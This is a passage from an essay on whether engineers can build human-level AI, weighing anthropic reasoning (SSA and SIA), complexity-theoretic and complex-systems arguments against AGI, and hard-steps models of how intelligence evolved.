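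If that is right, the number of observers like us depends mainly on how much computing power advanced civilisations control. Intelligence has to evolve often enough for these civilisations to claim a large share of the resources suitable for computing, but evolving more often than that would add few observers. Intelligence could therefore be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nowhere near as rare as 1 in 10^1000. The reasoning also directly supports the view that AI is feasible, since advanced AI would make huge simulated populations easier to produce.

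### What SSA implies about intelligence

SSA gives the critics' objection a formal basis. If the reference class consists of evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the fact that humans evolved does not by itself change the odds, apart from the small correction for the possibility that nobody exists.

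Other facts about Earth can still be informative. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. One implies that echolocation occurs on 1% of planets with observers like us, and the other implies that it occurs on all of them. Finding echolocation on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, because human-level intelligence could have evolved without it. The same reasoning does not work for anything our ancestors needed. The origin of life, complex cells and the first nervous systems might each have required enormous luck, but we would have found them in our past anyway. Under SSA, the useful evidence therefore comes from abilities that evolved outside the human line, such as the intelligence of octopuses and crows, and from the dates of major steps in evolution.

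This depends on who is in the reference class. Even in God's Coin Toss, SSA gives heads a probability of 100/101 only if the class includes people in the higher-numbered rooms. If it contains only people who know they are in rooms 1 to 10, every member shares your evidence on either outcome, and the probability stays at one half. Isaacs and colleagues ask whether the class should include pangolins, ants or supercomputers, which SSA does not specify.

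The choice of reference class could reverse SSA's conclusion about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Suppose the class includes every conscious animal. Under Hard Intelligence, animals could live on a great many planets while almost none of those planets produced a human-level mind. A random member of the class would then be about 10^1000 times less likely to have such a mind than under Non-hard Intelligence. Our own intelligence would become overwhelming evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, and SSA would lead to the same conclusion as SIA. Anyone who uses SSA to support the objection therefore has to explain why animals don't belong in the class, since SSA doesn't limit the class to beings that can ask the question.

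Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. In their view, the choice of class does not affect any substantive conclusion if one reasons about proportions instead of population sizes and makes the class large enough for the question. This is hard to apply here because they count "conscious observers", a term they deliberately leave vague, and it matters a great deal whether the term covers creatures that would exist even where human-level intelligence never evolved.

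### Choosing between the rules

The standard objection to SIA is that it lets people settle scientific questions without doing any science. Bostrom and Ćirković imagine physicists choosing between two equally well-supported theories. Both give the universe the same size, but one implies a trillion times as many observers per unit of space. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists not to bother with their experiment, because SIA already favours the more crowded universe by a trillion to one. The philosopher bets on the result and loses. The chance that the experiment was misleading is one in a million, so the philosopher still thinks the crowded universe is a million times as likely and accepts a second bet. Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ in much the same way as the physicists' two theories, so anyone who finds this philosopher foolish should hesitate to use SIA to defend the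 evolutionary argument.

SIA also has trouble with infinity. If someone gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like them, SIA raises that probability to 1. This is implausibly confident, and it threatens the result that made SIA useful to supporters of the evolutionary argument. A large enough infinite universe contains infinitely many observers like us under both Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence, so counting them no longer favours either. Recovering the factor of 10^1000 requires a further rule for comparing infinite populations, perhaps by their density, and cosmologists have not agreed on one.

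SSA has paradoxes of its own. In the "doomsday argument", as Isaacs and colleagues present it, a device has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life in 2200. If it fails, humanity will spread through the universe and last a billion years. Suppose that future would contain a billion times as many people. Under SSA, finding yourself among the earliest humans is a billion times as likely if the device works. The odds therefore shift from a million to one against disaster to about a thousand to one in favour. SIA avoids this conclusion because it first makes the populous future a billion times as likely, which cancels the shift.

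Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* shows how strange the results can be when the reference class includes all observers. In one of his cases, Adam and Eve will have billions of descendants if they have a child. They firmly decide to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Being among the first two people would be extraordinarily unlikely if billions were to follow, so by this reasoning Adam should confidently expect the deer. Bostrom and Ćirković try to avoid such results without adopting SIA by allowing a person's reference class to change with what that person knows at the time.

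Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that this doesn't work. Suppose Adam does not yet know that he is the first human. If he thinks he could be anyone, learning that he is Adam must lead him to favour the hypothesis that few people will ever live, unless he had already favoured the hypothesis that many will, as SIA recommends. Adelstein adds that SSA is presumptuous too. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us, a believer in SSA would have a reason to reject that evidence, because being born so late would be surprising. And people who accept SIA need not be as stubborn as the presumptuous philosopher, since they should not be certain that SIA is correct.

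Another proposal uses no random sampling. The statistician Radford Neal suggested in 2006 that one should take into account everything one knows, including the fact that someone with exactly one's own memories exists. Such a person is very unlikely to arise on any given planet, so in a finite universe the chance that one exists somewhere rises almost in proportion to the number of inhabited planets. This gives nearly the same answer as SIA. Brewer and colleagues calculate that someone who began with no idea how common life was, even to the nearest power of ten, would become 99.9% sure from their own existence alone that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand, which they find unreasonable. Their alternative adds a step in which the reasoner is selected at random from all observers. The conclusion then no longer follows, so the disagreement is about whether that step is justified.

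*Against Self-Location* (2024) raises the possibility that nobody is rationally required to adopt any of these rules. If so, and if no experiment can show which way of assigning such probabilities is right, it's unclear why scientists should follow SSA or anything like it. Isaacs and colleagues are less sceptical, but they too say there is "no settled method".

Shulman and Bostrom concluded in 2012 that the selection effect does not cripple the evolutionary argument. SIA strongly supports the evolvability premise, and SSA may give it moderate support once the details of evolutionary history are included. The problem with infinite worlds makes the support from SIA less secure. Even without that problem, someone unsure which rule to use can't just adopt the more favourable answer. Suppose they give each rule a 50% chance of being right and start with even odds on the two hypotheses. SIA would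 reduce the probability of Hard Intelligence to almost nothing, while SSA would leave it near one half. The average is about 25%, which is still a serious possibility. Most of the evidence that could reduce it further has to come from the evolutionary record.

### What survives the objection

The objection removes a reason to think that intelligence evolved easily, but gives no reason to think that it was hard to evolve. It also doesn't affect the evolutionary argument's weakest conclusion, that human-level AI is possible, or the argument that engineers could copy a brain, since neither depends on how often intelligence evolves.

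The selection effect does not distort the evidence from AI research either. People would exist whether or not AI programs worked, so they can treat engineers' successes and failures as ordinary evidence.

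## The case that engineering cannot follow where evolution led

Someone can accept that human intelligence evolved without extraordinary luck and still doubt that engineers can match it. This means rejecting the transfer premise, which critics have done on several grounds. Some conclude that human-substitute AI is impossible, some that it is possible in principle but not in practice, and some only that it will take a long time.

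### Learning human behaviour from examples

Most recent AI relies on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following handwritten rules. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that this cannot produce human-level AI in any realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't deny that such AI is possible in principle. But they claim that learning human behaviour from examples is intractable, meaning that the resources required soon become astronomical as situations become more complex.

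They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions. The engineer can collect example after example of what people do in different situations, with no errors or bias in the data, and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is also certain to exist.

The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, represents each situation *s* as a string of *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complex the situations are. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*(*s*) is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*. The engineer draws samples from *D*, a distribution of situations paired with behaviours, and must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which:

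Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*(*s*)] ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing. If people might do any of 3 things out of 1,000 possible behaviours, a guess succeeds 0.3% of the time. The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. The engineer also needs only a small probability of finding such a program, subject to the same limit on how fast it can shrink.

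This is a very low standard. If learning even this much about human behaviour were intractable, engineers could not expect to train a machine to do nearly all human work.

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each consisting of a string of *n* digits and a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can predict the label every time, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given the standard assumption that no fast method exists for a large class of hard problems. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

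1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly no perfect program exists.

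The fast method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only seems to resemble a human mind. They add that building the mind in parts would not help, because a fast way to make and join the parts would be a fast way to make the whole. If they are right, engineers could not use the step-by-step construction Moravec recommended.

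*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The engineer's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, and may have nothing to do with people. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and fail on these examples without contradiction. The proof uses the letter *D* for both distributions, which hides the difference. Requiring the method to learn from every such distribution would close the gap, but the theorem would then show only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

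Guerzhoy argues that the proof must be flawed by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics uses nothing specific to human beings, so the proof would also show that no program can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, although programs have done so since 2012. It would even show that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

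Programs can learn such tasks because the data have structure. Photographs contain edges and objects, and people's chess moves obey the rules of chess. A learning method also has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others, and it can succeed if that bias suits the data. A proof about human behaviour would have to describe the structure of that behaviour and show that no feasible method has a suitable bias, and van Rooij and colleagues do neither.

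The theorem is limited to distributions that a computer can sample quickly, but Guerzhoy replies that these still include data scrambled by a cryptographic function, which no one has shown to be typical of human behaviour. A defender might answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some of what they do must be unlearnable. But people need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data include their written steps, learning may become easy. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner could predict the result, but this would be weak evidence that a machine couldn't do the person's job.

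The dispute has changed little since then. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from the same group, restates the theorem without addressing Guerzhoy's objection and says that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

The objection seems to me decisive against the proof, though not against its conclusion.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But children learn to behave like people from a few years of experience, so suitable biases exist, at least in brains. Evolution supplied them, and the theorem does not show how hard they were to find. Even a repaired proof would show only how the resources needed grow as situations become more complex, and would not by itself establish how much is needed to handle the situations an accountant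 or a nurse meets.

### Systems that nobody can model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. A computer can only run algorithms, and in their view an algorithm has to implement a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body and brain in their surroundings, which they say nobody can model well enough to reproduce what it does.

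They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as clockwork, which behave in ways that equations can capture. Complex systems, such as the weather and the economy, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond to context and develop new kinds of behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), which discusses the book's first edition, adds the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all their connections, but the reviewer notes that they still could not model its behaviour.

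Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, each round. The average across players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average wealth across all possible outcomes is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about 0.5% of their stake left.

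This matters for machine learning because a program's results on past examples reliably predict its future results only if the future resembles the past in the right way. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing new kinds of situation, so no sample of past behaviour, however large, can be adequate.

Non-ergodicity alone is not enough to establish this conclusion, because the gamble is non-ergodic and yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on their other claim, that nobody can find adequate models of those systems.

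That claim is less absolute than their title suggests. They argue that no machine will ever achieve AGI because nobody can obtain the equations and starting state of a brain, which contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They don't claim that a complex system's behaviour would be impossible to compute if someone knew both. Their argument is therefore that AGI is infeasible, although they present it as an argument that AGI is impossible.

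They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict its open-ended surroundings. That is true, but it doesn't count against the brain emulation that Chalmers described. A human accountant can't predict everything that will happen at work either, and a simulated one would only need to cope with surprises as well as the original.

Rapaport makes the general version of this reply in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). A machine can produce the same results as a person without following the same internal procedure, and AI needs only the results. The results don't have to be perfect, because human results aren't. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport would ask whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compare a machine's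 partial copy of the mind to a weather forecast, which is useful even though it leaves out almost everything about the atmosphere.

Rapaport also denies that Landgrebe and Smith have proved anything to be impossible. As an example of mathematical impossibility, they cite the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no comparable proof of their own. They show at most that current mathematics cannot fully model complex systems, and rely on leading physicists who doubted that any future mathematics would. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, which their descendants invented. People also build things they can't model completely, such as steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves count as complex systems.

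Evolution is a further difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith, because natural selection produced the brain without a mathematical model of it. A complex system can therefore arise without anyone describing it first. They would answer that a trained program is itself a model, limited by the data used to train it. The brain, they say, can respond adequately to new situations "without any preparation". But hundreds of millions of years of selection, and its owner's own experience, have prepared the brain extensively. The disagreement is then about how well a system prepared on old situations can handle new ones, which is a matter of degree that experiments can measure.

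In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* (2024), a reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith add that language models "do not know anything" and merely calculate likely sequences of symbols. They may be right that the models lack knowledge, but that would matter for human-substitute AI only if it made the models' work worse.

### Digital machines and planned designs

The computer scientist Edward Lee raised two narrower doubts in 2017. One is that AI runs on digital machines, which work with discrete symbols in separate steps. Natural processes have no such restriction, and Lee thinks they can very likely do things no digital computer can. But he accepts that nobody can settle whether human thought makes use of this freedom.

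If it does, digital computers might never reproduce everything a brain does, but engineers could build another kind of machine, as Chalmers replied to Penrose. A digital computer might also still be able to do a person's work. A digital copy of a brain would round off tiny quantities, and in a sensitive system small differences can grow until the copy and the original are thinking about different things. But a slight change in temperature could have a similar effect on the original, and an accountant can still get the accounts right when their thoughts take a different path.

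Lee also argues that planned software is unlikely to match a brain, because evolution can produce far more sophisticated results than a designer who plans everything from the top down. This objection applies best to programs that people write by hand.

Lee himself calls the disadvantage "real, but probably temporary", because people plan software less than they suppose. Programmers copy old code, alter it and combine it with other code, and users abandon what doesn't work. He compares this with a French philosopher's account of fishing boats in Brittany. Each builder copied an existing boat, and bad boats sank before anyone could copy them, so losses at sea shaped much of the design.

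Machine learning reduces the role of planning further. Engineers choose the program's structure and how it will train, but its detailed behaviour comes from the training. They don't need to understand every step of the solution, just as nobody had to understand the steps for natural selection to work. Lee's point about design is therefore an argument against an early date, and a weak one if a search can do most of the designing. The search could still be very expensive.

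### The part of work that needs judgement

Enrique Fernandez Macias, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, bases his argument on the nature of work rather than the brain. In *Can machines replace human workers?* (2026), he divides labour into an operational component, which is carrying out steps that someone can specify in advance, and an agentic component, which is interpreting situations, exercising judgement, adapting and innovating. He argues that machines can replace the first but not the second.

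On this view, whether a machine can take over a job depends on how an employer has organised it. His historical example is Taylorism, the early twentieth-century system of management that broke skilled jobs into simple movements and gave the decisions to managers. He argues that employers have typically removed workers' judgement from a job before mechanising it, so the machines that replaced craftsmen were replacing people who no longer had any decisions to make.

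Fernandez Macias recognises that AI seems able to interpret and adapt, but considers its agency simulated. He writes that a system with real agency could refuse and resist as human workers can. He concludes that AI cannot fully replace human labour while keeping its productive value. He bases this on what agency is rather than on the limits of current technology, so he is denying that full substitution is possible at all.

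But an employer pays for the results of judgement. A pharmacist might refuse to fill a prescription because it would be dangerous. If a machine refused the same prescriptions for the same reasons, patients would be just as safe, whether or not its refusal was genuine. Fernandez Macias would need to show that simulated judgement leads to worse decisions, but his paper presents a conceptual framework, not empirical findings. Some buyers, such as the armies Gubrud worried about, might even prefer a machine that could not resist.

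The history of Taylorism is also inconclusive. Earlier machines could not interpret a situation, so employers had to simplify work before a machine could do it. Whether they will have to do the same for AI depends on how well AI can do unsimplified work.

Fernandez Macias also allows for a future in which a few people hold all the agency and machines do everything else. He calls this dystopian, and it would not count as full replacement in his terms. But with only a handful of owners making the decisions, machines would be doing nearly all the work people now do. So even if his argument is correct, most people could lose their jobs.

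### What workers learn from other people

Natural selection produced an ape that is unusually good at learning from others, but skills such as accounting still had to be developed and taught. Our species existed for well over 200,000 years before anyone kept written accounts. A skilled worker today still needs about two decades of upbringing and education, which depend on a society with a language, schools, tools and experienced colleagues. An engineer who matched only what evolution achieved would build something like a newborn's brain, which could not do a skilled worker's job.

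This objection shows that matching the brain is only part of the task. It is a reason to expect human-substitute AI later, not to consider it impossible or infeasible. If a machine had to grow up at a child's pace, any forecast based on when engineers could build its brain would be twenty years too early.

But machines can learn from the same culture, in some ways more easily than people can. People have written down much of what they know, and a program can read far more of it than any student. A person's skills are also lost when they die, and each new accountant has to be trained separately, whereas once one program has learned accountancy, its owner can copy it.

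Culture also makes the engineers' task easier in one respect. If people owe much of their ability to what earlier generations worked out, natural selection only had to produce a good learner, and engineers only have to do the same. They can then give that learner a library, which no early human had.

The reply is weaker for skills that nobody has written down. A plumber knows by feel how far to tighten a joint, and a good nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this practical intelligence works unconsciously and that no suitable training data could exist for it. That goes too far, because apprentices acquire such skills by practising and seeing what happens, and a robot could also tighten joints and find out which ones leak.

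Rapaport suggests raising an AI from "childhood" among people, much as Turing proposed, so that it could acquire social and ethical abilities as children do. He accepts that this would require a new theory of learning. It could also be slow. A robot can test a pipe joint in seconds, but a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and faster computers don't shorten the wait. Management work may therefore take longer to automate than work whose results are quick to check.

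Workers also add to the culture they learn from. Tax laws change, customers want new things, and people develop better methods and teach them to each other. A machine that could only learn what people had already worked out would gradually fall behind unless people kept supplying new examples. To replace workers permanently, it would have to make some of those discoveries itself.

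## How hard intelligence was to evolve

Unless one accepts SIA, most support for the evolvability premise has to come from the evolutionary record, mainly the intelligence of other animals and the dates of the major steps towards humans.

### Intelligence in other lineages

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages. Octopuses are an example. The last ancestor they share with humans lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. They have good memories, communicate visually and use tools, such as coconut shells that some carry to hide in.

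Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. Wild crows hunt insects with tools they make from sticks and leaves, pass on patterns of tool use, and deceive other birds to protect their food stores. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later found that wild-caught crows of her species often bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have adapted a habit rather than invented a technique.

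Our last common ancestor with elephants lived about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number, seem to show empathy and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that describes them as comparable to the non-human great apes.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) supports this general picture. It describes tool use and problem-solving in many species, and cites a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals.

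Octopuses, crows and elephants are evidence against some of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that it was extremely hard, divided according to where the barrier might lie: 25% at or before the first nervous systems, 15% between those and a crow-like brain, and 10% between a crow-like brain and a human one. The animals nearly eliminate the 15%, because evolution would have needed the same extraordinary luck several times on one planet. If the other possibilities fit the animal evidence equally well, the probability that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve falls from 50% to about 41%. Someone who already thought a barrier in the middle stage was very unlikely would change their estimate much less.

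Even this evidence may be weak, because an octopus's brain may produce intelligent behavior with methods that, like a chess program's, don't extend to human-level thought. If so, we can't infer much about how hard human-level intelligence was to evolve from how easily octopus intelligence did.

These species also share whatever luck their common ancestors had. The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, which may have evolved only once, though some zoologists suspect that comb jellies evolved theirs separately. An inherited trait can also make later ones easier to evolve. Eyes evolved independently perhaps 40 times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the worm's biology may likewise have been both essential to later intelligence and very unlikely to evolve.

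### Why there is no second humanity

No living species except ours has human-level intelligence. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a dispute between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan about what this implies. Mayr thought that one success among some 50 billion species suggested that intelligence was unlikely to evolve. Sagan replied that there may be many unlikely routes to intelligence, which together make it likely.

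Our lack of equals is weaker evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve than Mayr supposed. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche of dominant tool-user, which leaves little room for a second species to evolve the same abilities. If another species had evolved them first, its members would probably be the ones asking why they had no equals. Most civilisations would therefore find no equals on their own planet even if intelligence evolved fairly easily.

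Neanderthals may have come close to being a second case of human-level intelligence. But they were such close relatives of modern humans that they shared nearly all of our evolutionary history, and so nearly all of the same luck. Their existence therefore shows little about how often evolution would produce something like a person from a crow or an elephant.

### Carter's argument from our late arrival

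In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that when humans appeared suggests that intelligence is rare. He compared how long evolution would typically need to produce a civilisation, if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely, with how long a planet like Earth actually stays habitable, which depends on its star. The sun is slowly brightening and will probably make Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years, so humans appeared after roughly four-fifths of the available time.

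Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically takes to produce a civilisation should be related to the lifetime of a star. The two would be similar only by coincidence, so the typical time is probably either much shorter or much longer than the period a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, a civilisation should have appeared when the Earth was young, so Carter concluded that it is much longer. Most habitable planets would then never produce a civilisation, and those that did would tend to do so late, as Earth did.

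This argument relies on the selection effect and counts against the evolvability premise. It is weaker if something other than low odds could have delayed the evolution of humans.

### The hard-steps model

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through a series of steps, some of them hard. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares passing such steps to throwing dice. Two sixes in a row are likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

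Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, explains the consequences with an example about picking locks. Someone has an hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trying numbers at random. The first lock has one dial of ten digits, the second has two, and so on up to five. The attempt nearly always fails. In the rare successes, the average times are these:

| Lock | Usual average time | Average time in successful attempts |
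|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left at the end | | 14 minutes |

The fifth lock usually takes ten times as long to open as the fourth, but in successful attempts both take the same time. Even a lock that usually takes a million years would take about a quarter of an hour in a successful attempt. Someone who heard only about the successes could tell that the first two locks were easy, but not how hard the others were.

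The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose that once the previous step is complete, step *i* has a constant chance λ*i* of happening per unit of time. The chance that it happens within a time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*i* × *t*), which is very close to λ*i* × *t* if the step is hard. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them are complete by time *t* is about

λ1 × λ2 × … × λ*n* × *t*^*n* / *n*!

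The division by *n*! is there because only one of the *n*! possible orders is the right one. To get the chance that all the steps are complete by the end of the habitable window, *T*, one replaces *t* with *T*. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the probability that the steps were complete by time *t*, given that they were completed within the window at all:

(*t*/*T*)^*n*

The rates cancel, so the result doesn't depend on how hard each step was, provided they were all hard. On the planets where all *n* steps happen in time, they are scattered through the window like darts thrown at random at a line. The average gap between steps is *T*/(*n* + 1), and the average time left after the last step is the same.

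The time left on Earth therefore roughly limits the number of hard steps. Suppose that the window is 5.5 billion years long and 1.1 billion years remain, so that humans appeared after 4.4 billion. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing at least this early is (4.4/5.5)^7 = 0.8^7, or about 21%, which is too high to rule out seven. With 20 hard steps the chance would be about 1%, and with 100 it would be about 2 in 10 billion. Evolution can't have needed hundreds of hard steps.

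Estimates of how many hard steps there were vary, and one planet's history isn't enough to determine the number precisely. Carter first suggested one or two, when he thought the Earth had about 5 billion habitable years left, and raised this to five or six after climate research lowered that estimate to about 1 billion. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calculates 3.9 steps from the time remaining, but 12.5 from the roughly 400 million years that life took to appear.

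The model also implies that life's early start on Earth is only modest evidence that life begins easily. If a hard step succeeds within the window, it can do so fairly quickly however improbable it was. This weakens a popular argument, made by Lineweaver and Davis in 2002 and recounted in Inference's *A Lonely Universe*, that the faster life appeared on Earth, the more probable it is elsewhere.

### The last six million years

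Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last produced human intelligence. The other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that at least one occurred in the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that at most one hard step has probably occurred since the split.

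A single improbable accident could be enough to defeat the evolvability premise. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay posted on an online forum, describes a possible case in which a chimp-like ancestor acquired, by extraordinary luck, a component of intelligence that gradual improvement would almost never produce. Ordinary selection would then have quickly adapted the rest of the brain to use it. The fossil record would show the same rapid change as if human intelligence had been easy to reach. The hard-steps model limits how many such accidents there were, but not how improbable each one was.

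The model can also fail to reveal a barrier that involves no waiting. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a planet where nervous systems evolve quickly, but the first kind to appear takes over all the available niches. If most kinds can't develop into human-level brains, most planets reach a dead end. On the few that avoid it, evolutionary events happen at normal times, so the inhabitants could not tell from the timing that they were lucky.

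### Extraordinary luck or a slow planet

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's reasoning into a Bayesian calculation. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They estimated how long each would typically take, rather than assuming that it was hard. They began by treating every order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10^19 years as equally likely. The lower limit is roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, allowing for the fact that nobody would exist to observe a failure.

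These starting assumptions implied an 18% probability that the four transitions had more than a 1% chance of finishing while the Earth was habitable. After the update, that probability was 0.03%, and there was about an 89% probability that the chance was below 1 in 10^24. The observable universe has only about 10^24 stars, so if intelligent life elsewhere needs similar transitions, we could well be alone.

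This result depends only partly on the fossil dates. They are strong evidence against very fast transitions, because a step that took a billion years on Earth is unlikely to take 100 million on average. But they can't distinguish a typical wait of a trillion years from one of 10^19 years, because observers who did evolve would see much the same history in both cases. The probability assigned to extreme rarity therefore depends on the longest typical wait one allows at the start. To leave even a 10% probability that the four transitions had better than a one-in-ten chance, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to rule out typical waits longer than about 16 billion years, a limit they consider unrealistic.

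They defend the long waits by arguing that some transitions may have required an exact combination of rare events. If a step needs *N* two-way switches to be in the right position, and getting only some of them right brings no benefit, a random search has to try about 2^*N* combinations. Human language could be like this if the ability to build phrases inside other phrases required several genetic changes that were useless separately. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom have argued that selection shaped language gradually, as it did the eye. Language is the transition in the calculation that matters most for AI, and researchers disagree about whether it arose through a lucky leap or a series of small improvements.

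Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They offer other explanations for why each of the usual candidates seems to have happened only once, and why humans arrived so late. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they accept that the candidates are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts.

An event may look unique because the other examples died out. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because one of their ancestors absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a unique event until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had gained photosynthesis in a similar way from a different bacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody could have told that the event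 had happened twice.

The first success may also prevent a second. Early photosynthesisers may have outcompeted any later rivals before the rivals' chemistry was fully developed. Mills and colleagues add that the oxygen released by photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began, so new life could no longer start in the same way.

Oxygen is also central to their explanation of the dates. The atmosphere contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, while an open fire needs about 88%. The Earth has therefore been suitable for humans for only about the last 9% of its history. The slow rise of oxygen is a reason for a long delay, though Carter had found it "hard to think of any particular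 reason" for one.

If that is right, we didn't arrive late. Suppose the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years. We then appeared only about 27% of the way through it, which leaves no coincidence for Carter to explain. The hard-steps formula also implies that few hard steps are likely to have happened within this shorter window. If there were three, the chance of completing them this early would be 0.27^3, or about 2%.

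Carter had considered this objection in 2007. He agreed that a late rise in oxygen would lower the estimated number of hard steps if astronomy or geology had set its date. But living things produced the oxygen, and he thought the rise probably resulted from an earlier hard step, in which case the extraordinary luck had only come earlier. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise may have been only a matter of time. They concede that if the rise was improbable, it would itself count as a hard step.

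Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether oxygen could overturn their result. They assumed that vertebrates could not live on land before oxygen rose, and that intelligence could not evolve before vertebrates lived on land. Faster transitions became more probable, but they still found a probability of more than 60% that the odds were worse than 1 in 10^12. This result also depends heavily on the very long waits allowed in their starting assumptions.

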